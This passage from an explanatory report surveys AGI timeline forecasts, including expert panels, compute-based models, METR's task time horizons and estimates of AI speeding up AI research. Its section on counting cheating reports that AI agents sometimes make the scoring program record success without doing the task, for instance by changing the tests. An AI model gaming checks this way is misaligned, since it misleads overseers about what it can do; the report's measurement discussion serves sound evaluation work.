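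These two medians are only three years apart, even though the institute chose one group for its knowledge of AI and the other for its record of accurate forecasts. On software, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts. The institute asked when an AI model would achieve an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. So AI experts don't seem to expect human-level AI within a few decades only because they overrate their own field. The two groups may still share some errors, since they read much of the same evidence and can see each other's published forecasts.

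The panel's experts disagree about as widely as the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. In 2025 the institute asked them how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

According to Portfolio, the public forecast less progress than the experts on 71% of the panel's questions. The experts in turn expect much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

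### The dispute over the 2025 scenarios

Nobody has a test that would settle whether AGI exists. Asking what most panelists will agree on avoids this problem, because a panel vote gives a definite answer. But forecasting the vote is different from forecasting the arrival of AGI, and in 2025 the institute confused the two in its own report.

The institute described three ways that AI might develop by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform anything. The moderate scenario lies between them. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

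In November 2025 a critic pointed out that the experts had forecast what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened, not the probability that it would happen. The two can differ a lot. For example, an expert might give the rapid scenario a 10% chance, and expect 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 15% to choose it if progress is slower. Her forecast of the panel's vote for it would then be 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15%, or 21.5%, more than twice the probability she gives the scenario.

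The institute corrected its description after the criticism. The critic had also objected that the question had no option for less progress than the slow scenario. A panelist who expected AI to disappoint even as an assistant would have had to count that outcome as slow progress, and readers of the report couldn't have known that the panelist expected less.

The 2026 AGI question uses the same kind of vote, but the institute says so more clearly, and the vote probably distorts the answer less. Most panelists would presumably wait for strong evidence before agreeing that AGI exists, so the forecast dates would be later than the panel's dates for AGI itself, although nobody has measured by how much.

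The panel's experts expect AGI later than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys expect HLMI, even though the institute's AGI is in most respects an easier target, since it doesn't have to do physical work or be cheaper than people. The experts give a median of 2050, and that is only if AGI arrives this century, while the researchers who took the December 2024 survey put HLMI at 2042. The panel had also seen sixteen more months of progress than those researchers. The delay before a vote may explain part of the difference, but the detailed definition may also have made the panelists more cautious, much as thinking about surgeons and salespeople may make researchers give later dates for FAOL.

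## Extrapolating from computing power and from task length

Forecasters can extend a measured trend instead of asking people for dates, but they still have to choose which trend to use and what level counts as success. For decades they mostly used the falling price of computing power. Since 2025, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has drawn more attention.

### The price of a brain's worth of computing

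The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computation a brain performs and used that to predict when a computer that fast would be affordable. In his 1998 essay *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he started from the retina, because engineers had already written programs that similarly detected edges and movement in images. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, and the retina makes about a million detections ten times a second, so matching it would take 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, which gives 10^14. Moravec expected cheap machines of that speed in the 2020s.

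The inventor Ray Kurzweil instead estimated the brain's computing power from the connections between its neurons. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The result, 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, is 200 times Moravec's figure. If the price of computing halves every eighteen months, a factor of 200 delays the predicted date by only about eleven years, so even a large error about the brain has a limited effect on this type of forecast.

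Moravec's hardware forecast was good. In 2022 a graphics card that cost about $1,600 could do roughly 8 × 10^13 operations a second. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach his higher figure by about 2020, but none came close.

But fast hardware did not bring human-level AI. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had used a lower estimate of 10^13 calculations per second and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach it before 2010. IBM's Roadrunner, which cost roughly $100 million, reached 10^15 in 2008. At that price, $10 million would have bought about ten times the speed he had estimated, but nobody had a program with human intelligence to run on such a machine.

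### Cotra's biological anchors

A brain's speed suggests how much computing power a human-level program might need to run. Training a modern AI system takes far more computation than running it. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast around the computation needed for training in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. She defined transformative AI as software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

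Cotra began by asking how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used six comparisons with biology and gave each a weight:

| Comparison | What sets the amount of training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human childhood | The computation a brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 operations | 5% |
| Evolution | The computation of all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past, about 10^41 operations | 10% |
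| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Brain-like network, short tasks | Feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Brain-like network, medium tasks | Feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Brain-like network, long tasks | Feedback after weeks or years | 15% |

She left the remaining 10% for the possibility that even these amounts would be too small.

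Task length matters in the last three comparisons because a network has to work through each training example before its performance can be scored. Suppose it uses 10^16 operations for each second of an example and needs 10^14 examples. Training then takes 10^32 operations if each example lasts 100 seconds, and 10^35 if each lasts about a day, or 10^5 seconds.

Cotra then projected three trends. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this would double every two years until it reached 1% of US economic output. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year when

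spending × operations per dollar ≥ operations needed

The table shows this calculation for a system that would have needed 10^35 operations in 2020. It uses round numbers close to Cotra's, including 10^17 operations per dollar in 2020 and a halving of the operations needed every two and a half years as algorithms improve.

| Year | Largest training budget | Operations it buys | Operations needed |
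|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $6 billion | 9 × 10^27 | 6 × 10^33 |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 5 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^32 |
| 2050 | $500 billion | 2 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^31 |

The budget becomes sufficient in about 2046. Cotra repeated the calculation for the whole range of requirements, and her median was around 2050. In August 2022 she moved the median to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from about 15% to 35%. One reason was that she now thought AI would only need to be able to automate AI research, and that developers might be able to train it on fairly short tasks.

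Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, attacked the whole approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and AI programs use computation in such different ways that the amount one needs says almost nothing about the other, and that the real requirement depends on algorithms nobody has invented yet. He also pointed out that Cotra's median obeyed "Platt's law", a joke that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away. (Her 2022 median was only eighteen years away, which fits the other version of the joke.)

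Yudkowsky is right that the anchors don't measure the requirement. They span 17 factors of ten, each of which moves the date by roughly three or four years, so the median depends heavily on weights that Cotra chose by judgment. Still, spreading probability over that range is reasonable when the answer is unknown, and it lets later evidence rule out parts of the range. For example, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, by outside estimates. That is some twenty times the raw childhood figure, and GPT-4 could not do most human work.

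The assumption about algorithms has proved the least accurate. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. Using that halving time in the example above moves the date from about 2046 to 2033, although nobody knows whether such fast progress can last or whether it applies to abilities that no model has yet. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates of computation-based models now fall in the 2030s.

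### Measuring tasks in human hours

Forecasters who extrapolate from computing power have to guess what abilities it will produce. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures those abilities directly. Cotra, who now works there, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her January forecasts of AI's software skills already felt much too conservative a month later.

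METR's measure is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR pays skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists, who average about five years' experience, to complete each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. METR also gives the tasks to AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act in steps. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent now attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.

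METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to each model's successes and failures:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.386/β), where 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 4.

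For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and β of 0.6, the curve gives a 92% chance of completing a one-hour task, 65% for eight hours and 35% for 32 hours. The 80% horizon is a little over three hours. These are averages over many tasks, so a model may always succeed at a two-hour task and always fail at another of the same length. METR found that on tasks of one and a half to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

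The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work by itself. A model often finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

### The measurements from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
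| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The first five rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks in January. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models. The correction lowered them by up to 20% and had less effect on early models, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The figure for Opus 4.6 postdates the correction and comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

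To get a growth rate, METR plots the horizons against release dates and fits an exponential trend, in which the horizon doubles every d days:

h(T) = h₀ × 2^((T − T₀)/d)

The doubling time d depends on the year the trend is measured from. METR estimated it at 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. A horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year at the slowest rate and 17-fold at the fastest. By November 2026 the usual figure was a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

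The faster recent growth could partly be an accident of how the difficulty of tasks for AI relates to the time they take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

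This weakens any growth rate that counts the early jump from GPT-4 to models with half-hour horizons. But it doesn't explain the growth after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already had a one-hour horizon. Between that model and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled 3.6 times in less than a year, or once every 97 days. Even if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was only five hours, the bottom of its interval, each doubling took about 150 days, still faster than the trend since 2019.

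### Extending the line

A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month. To get from 12 hours to 167, the horizon has to double log₂(167/12) = 3.8 times. At 89 days per doubling, that takes 338 days, so a model released in about January 2027 would have a 50% chance of completing a month-long task.

By the same calculation, reaching a work year of twelve such months takes 7.4 doublings. For the 80% horizon, the calculation starts from the 3 hours and 6 minutes that the Forecasting Research Institute reported for Mythos Preview.

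| Target | Doublings needed | 89 days each | Four months each | 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work month, 50% success | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | February 2028 |
| Work year, 50% success | 7.4 | November 2027 | July 2028 | January 2030 |
| Work month, 80% success | 5.8 | August 2027 | February 2028 | April 2029 |
| Work year, 80% success | 9.3 | June 2028 | April 2029 | March 2031 |

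The 80% rows borrow growth rates measured at 50%. METR has found the two trends very similar, but not identical.

The starting point is uncertain too. With a four-month doubling time, the predicted date for a month-long task is May 2027 if Opus 4.6 starts at 12 hours, October 2027 if it starts at 5 hours, and July 2026 if it starts at 66 hours. The doubling time matters more for more distant targets. The fastest and slowest rates give dates 13 months apart for a month-long task at 50% success, and almost three years apart for a year-long task at 80%.

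There are arguments for expecting either rate. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been rapidly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks and gets a reward for success. Once this takes up a large part of their computing budget, they can expand it only as fast as the budget grows. The argument for the faster rate is that AI now helps to develop new AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of that help.

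The data so far can't show where growth will stop. An S-shaped trend looks exponential in its early years, and METR says that if it fitted one now, small changes in the data would produce wildly different ceilings. METR prefers an exponential because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. That is a good reason to extend the trend by a few doublings. Nine doublings, however, would multiply the horizon by more than 500, about as much as the whole rise from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview at the 50% level. They would also extend the trend to tasks far longer than any on which METR has tested the relationship.

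The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected much slower growth than the trend implies. In April 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, the institute asked how long it would be at the end of the year, and the median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published its result for Mythos Preview, which was already close to that. From there, the horizon would reach eight hours in December 2026 even at the slowest rate in the table, at least a year before the median dates given by the panel's superforecasters and experts.

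### Too few long tasks

A test can only measure a model accurately if it includes tasks that are too hard for the model. By early 2026 METR was running out of such tasks. Its January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the other 26. When it added Mythos Preview in May, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

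This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes a post by David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

Small numbers of tasks had caused problems before. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that included the horizons of the best models of 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally. Changing the tasks can also change the results. When METR enlarged its suite in January, the estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4.

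The human times also contain errors. METR ignores people who failed a task. They would probably have needed longer than those who succeeded, so some tasks are harder than their recorded length suggests. In a reanalysis titled *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) estimates that allowing for the failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

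ErnestScribbler also found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that doubles every horizon raises the whole line without making it steeper. At four months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 changes the dates in the table by about five months. An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the times for long tasks would be misleadingly short, and true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data from METR.

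### How to count cheating

An agent sometimes gets the scoring program to record a success without doing the task, for instance by changing the test its work has to pass. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, and several people then review the flagged runs and correct the scores.

Counting these runs differently can change the result more than most of the other problems. Suppose all the tasks in a test take people 16 hours, and a model passes 60% of them, but half of its passes are cheats. With β again at 0.6, counting the cheats as successes gives a 50% horizon of about 26 hours. Counting them as failures lowers the pass rate to 30% and the horizon to about six hours. The difference is about two doublings, or eight months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

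Neither count is clearly correct. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the work, but it might have been able to without the shortcut. An employer would also want to know that it cheats. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an online reference page, reports that clean comparisons became harder later in 2026 because the strongest models either exceeded the test's range or undermined it by cheating.

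METR responded in November with new tests of the skills involved in AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned in the full title that these capabilities were "getting harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but results were weaker where a task called for judgment.

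### From long tasks to jobs

Even a perfectly measured one-month horizon wouldn't mean that AI could do a month of someone's job. METR rejects this interpretation of its figures, partly because the people it times start with almost no knowledge of the project. A two-hour task in the suite is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who has worked on the same software for years might need much less time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may replace far less than two hours of that person's work.

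The tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other areas, including self-driving and using a computer through its graphical interface. METR found exponential growth there too, but from very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several powers of ten. An area whose horizon is a hundredth of software's is 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years if both horizons double every four months. That would be a short delay for forecasts of automation, but the estimate depends on the growth rates staying similar.

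They may not stay similar, because a computer can check most of METR's tasks automatically, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, found a clear acceleration on several measures since developers introduced reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's agents also did worse on messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Mertens and colleagues found that AI's success declines much more gently with task length on ordinary job tasks than in METR's tests.

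Records of real work inside AI companies offer a partial check on METR's trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He finds that METR's trend would predict horizons 41 and 33 times as long from the models' general benchmark scores. Some of this gap comes from the difference between newcomers and experts, which he says could be as much as tenfold. That would still leave the predictions three or four times too long.

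Naam also argues that the gap is growing. The numbers in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) support him at high reliability but not at 50%. Between March and October, OpenAI's agents went from completing 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks to 46%, and from 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks to 35%. A logistic curve through the two points for each month (placing the tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives these rough horizons:

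| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than in METR's tests. The 80% horizon barely moved, because the agents improved a great deal on long tasks while the curve became flatter. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work by October. But if the pattern is real, the dates in the 80% rows of the earlier table are much too early for this kind of work, and those rows matter more to an employer than the 50% rows.

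Length wasn't the only thing that made OpenAI's tasks hard, either. Its agents succeeded on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that required writing code to serve models to users. A month-long project contains many kinds of work, and someone has to decide what is worth doing. METR tested a small part of that in November by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful.

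## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Extending a trend line assumes that progress will continue at about the same pace. The forecasters with the earliest dates instead expect each improvement to bring the next one sooner, because developers already use AI to build better AI. Even a modest speedup adds up. If the time horizon doubles every four months, nine doublings take three years, but if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take about two.

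Good made the basic argument in 1965, when he wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that it might not, because research tends to get harder as the easy improvements run out, and this can outweigh the help researchers get from better AI.

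### Faster research against harder ideas

Let A measure what AI research has achieved so far. When A doubles, developers need half as much computation to train an equally capable system. Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

yearly improvement in A = L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is research effort, and λ measures how much progress speeds up when effort increases. If λ is 0.8, ten times the effort makes progress about six times as fast. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.3, the same effort produces 19% less growth each time A doubles.

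Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ / A^β. As long as people do the research, companies have to keep hiring to stop this rate from falling. But suppose AI does the research, and effort rises in proportion to A. Then A takes the place of L, and the growth rate is proportional to

A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller. The table shows how long each doubling of A takes when λ is 0.8 and the first doubling takes a year.

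| Doubling of A | β = 0.3 | β = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 48 months |

With β at 0.3, even an infinite number of doublings would take only 41 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth, which in reality would reach some limit before then. With β at 1.3, progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

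Past growth gives a rough estimate of λ/β, because when research effort grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips 3.3-fold. If a third of research spending goes on staff and the rest on chips, effort has roughly tripled each year. Estimates of the yearly growth in A at the largest scale run from 2.5-fold to tenfold, so λ/β could be anywhere from 0.8 (log 2.5 / log 3) to 2.1 (log 10 / log 3). Growth accelerates only if λ/β is above 1, so this range is too wide to show whether it would.

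### A fixed supply of chips

AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.3, the accelerating case, but the number of chips stays fixed. If researchers and chips contribute equally to research effort, effort grows only with the square root of A. The exponent in the growth rate falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.1. Growth still accelerates, but the fifth doubling takes nine months instead of three. If researchers contribute only 30%, the exponent is −0.06 and growth slows. If every experiment needs a fixed number of chips that can't be reduced, extra AI researchers can't run more experiments.

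Nobody knows how well AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this in 2025, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. More efficient algorithms would reduce the computing power some experiments need, so a chip shortage would constrain research less.

AI may also help with only part of the work. Say training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computation to zero, training would still need half as much computation as before, so A would double and then stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

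AI could quickly get better at the skills that AI research needs without getting better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore model the two kinds of ability separately, so that one can accelerate without the other.

### The AI Futures Project's method

The AI Futures Project simulates this feedback many times with different assumptions. It first has to decide how capable an AI must be to count as an automated coder. The first version of its current model, from December 2025, used METR's time horizon for this. The project now says this method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what time horizon would be enough, or whether any would. In August 2026 it added two more ways to set the requirement.

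One measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so the group subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives a date of about May 2028. The full model also lets the doubling time shrink as AI takes over more of the coding, and his published median was half a year earlier.

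The starting value is hard to measure. Staff surveys at Anthropic gave an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026, but METR found only 1.04 to 1.2 in its own study. METR thinks its result is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If uplift was 1.2 in August, Kokotajlo's other numbers give a date in the spring of 2029, a year later.

The other new method uses the leading AI company's annual revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn and work out when revenue will reach that level. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on more than AI capability, such as profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

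All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the authors chose the inputs themselves and acknowledge that they may have subconsciously favored values that confirmed their existing views. Their medians also include adjustments for what the model leaves out. Lifland, for instance, moved his date later to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of data.

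| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The first two rows come from the Kokotajlo and colleagues update in April.

### The November revision

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues focused on a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. This arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. The whole group now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, although in August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

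Their main reason was METR's review of Anthropic, which attributed perhaps 80% of the doubling of the company's pace to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. In August, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

The group then tried several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. It also filtered its earlier simulations, keeping only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November, and got a median of February 2027. That last date deserves little weight because it relies on the few simulations that matched a result that was very unlikely under the model. If METR's estimate is right, some of the model's assumptions are probably wrong, and the remaining simulations still contain them. If the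 estimate is too high, the group threw out the more realistic simulations. The group looked into why the model had not predicted the acceleration but reached no strong conclusions.

The blogger thezvi thought the revision went in the right direction but a little too far. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless there was a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

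### How much AI is speeding up research

So a good deal depends on one investigation. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They looked at data on unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

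The result depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Infobae, METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but is much less sure that AI caused 80% of it.

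Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said publishing it could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

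Anthropic's earlier estimates of the acceleration were below a doubling. Documents released with two of its models put it at 1.5 times or more and at about 1.7 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump in early 2026 and no lasting change of pace.

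Companies' reports about their own work sound more dramatic. In informal polls, Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, since people put little effort into their answers and a gain in one person's speed doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Anthropic also reported in September that its Claude model led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim also rests on the company's own measurements, and people still set the research priorities.

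Even a real doubling of progress wouldn't show that the process can sustain itself. Suppose AI tools raise research effort 2.4-fold and then stop improving. With λ at 0.8, progress doubles, then slows as ideas get harder to find. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction using a number like the reproduction number in epidemiology. Improvements build on one another only when this number is above 1, which it can be before anyone notices an acceleration. Progress can also be rapid when the number is below 1.

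In September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI research was to this point. They calculated that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they put the actual gain at about 9%. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The 9% figure is probably too high because it relies partly on self-reports, though they see signs that it has been rising.

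The gap Naam found between benchmarks and real research is another reason for caution. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that time horizons on AI companies' internal tasks are two to three times shorter than on METR's tests, though it didn't find the gap growing rapidly. On software tasks that are easy to check, it estimates time horizons around 20 times longer than on METR's tests. If that is right, AI could be greatly speeding up the parts of research with clear scores while the other parts limit overall progress.

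Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a similar path in which AI first speeds up programmers, then handles parts of a project, and finally does whole research cycles by itself. They disagreed about what would happen next, and academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The sample probably leans toward people who take the idea seriously, since the interviewers found some by searching for papers on subjects like "intelligence explosion" and others through personal contacts.

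### What could slow it down

A company can copy an automated researcher in minutes, but chip factories and power stations take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better algorithms have historically accompanied growth in computing power, which electricity supplies, capital and the growth of the wider economy could all limit. The AI Futures Project assumes that computing power and staff will grow more slowly in later years. This is one reason its forecasts have such long tails, since the automated coder could take much longer to arrive if it doesn't come while both are growing fast.

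AI companies may run short of money before they run short of chips. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, increasing computing power 3.3-fold a year requires spending to grow 2.5-fold a year, or almost a hundredfold in five years. Companies could afford this for a while if their sales grew as fast as Anthropic's, which have risen about tenfold a year for several years. The AI Futures Project expects that growth to slow soon.

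METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, though, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

Companies can also choose to slow down. After security problems with its AI agents, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in its safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the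 head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not.

The pauses seem to have had little effect on timing so far. A two-week pause delays a project by two weeks at most, and by less if researchers have other work to do. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. A pause of a year or more, or a limit on computing power, would change these forecasts far more.

### Forecasts that assume full speed

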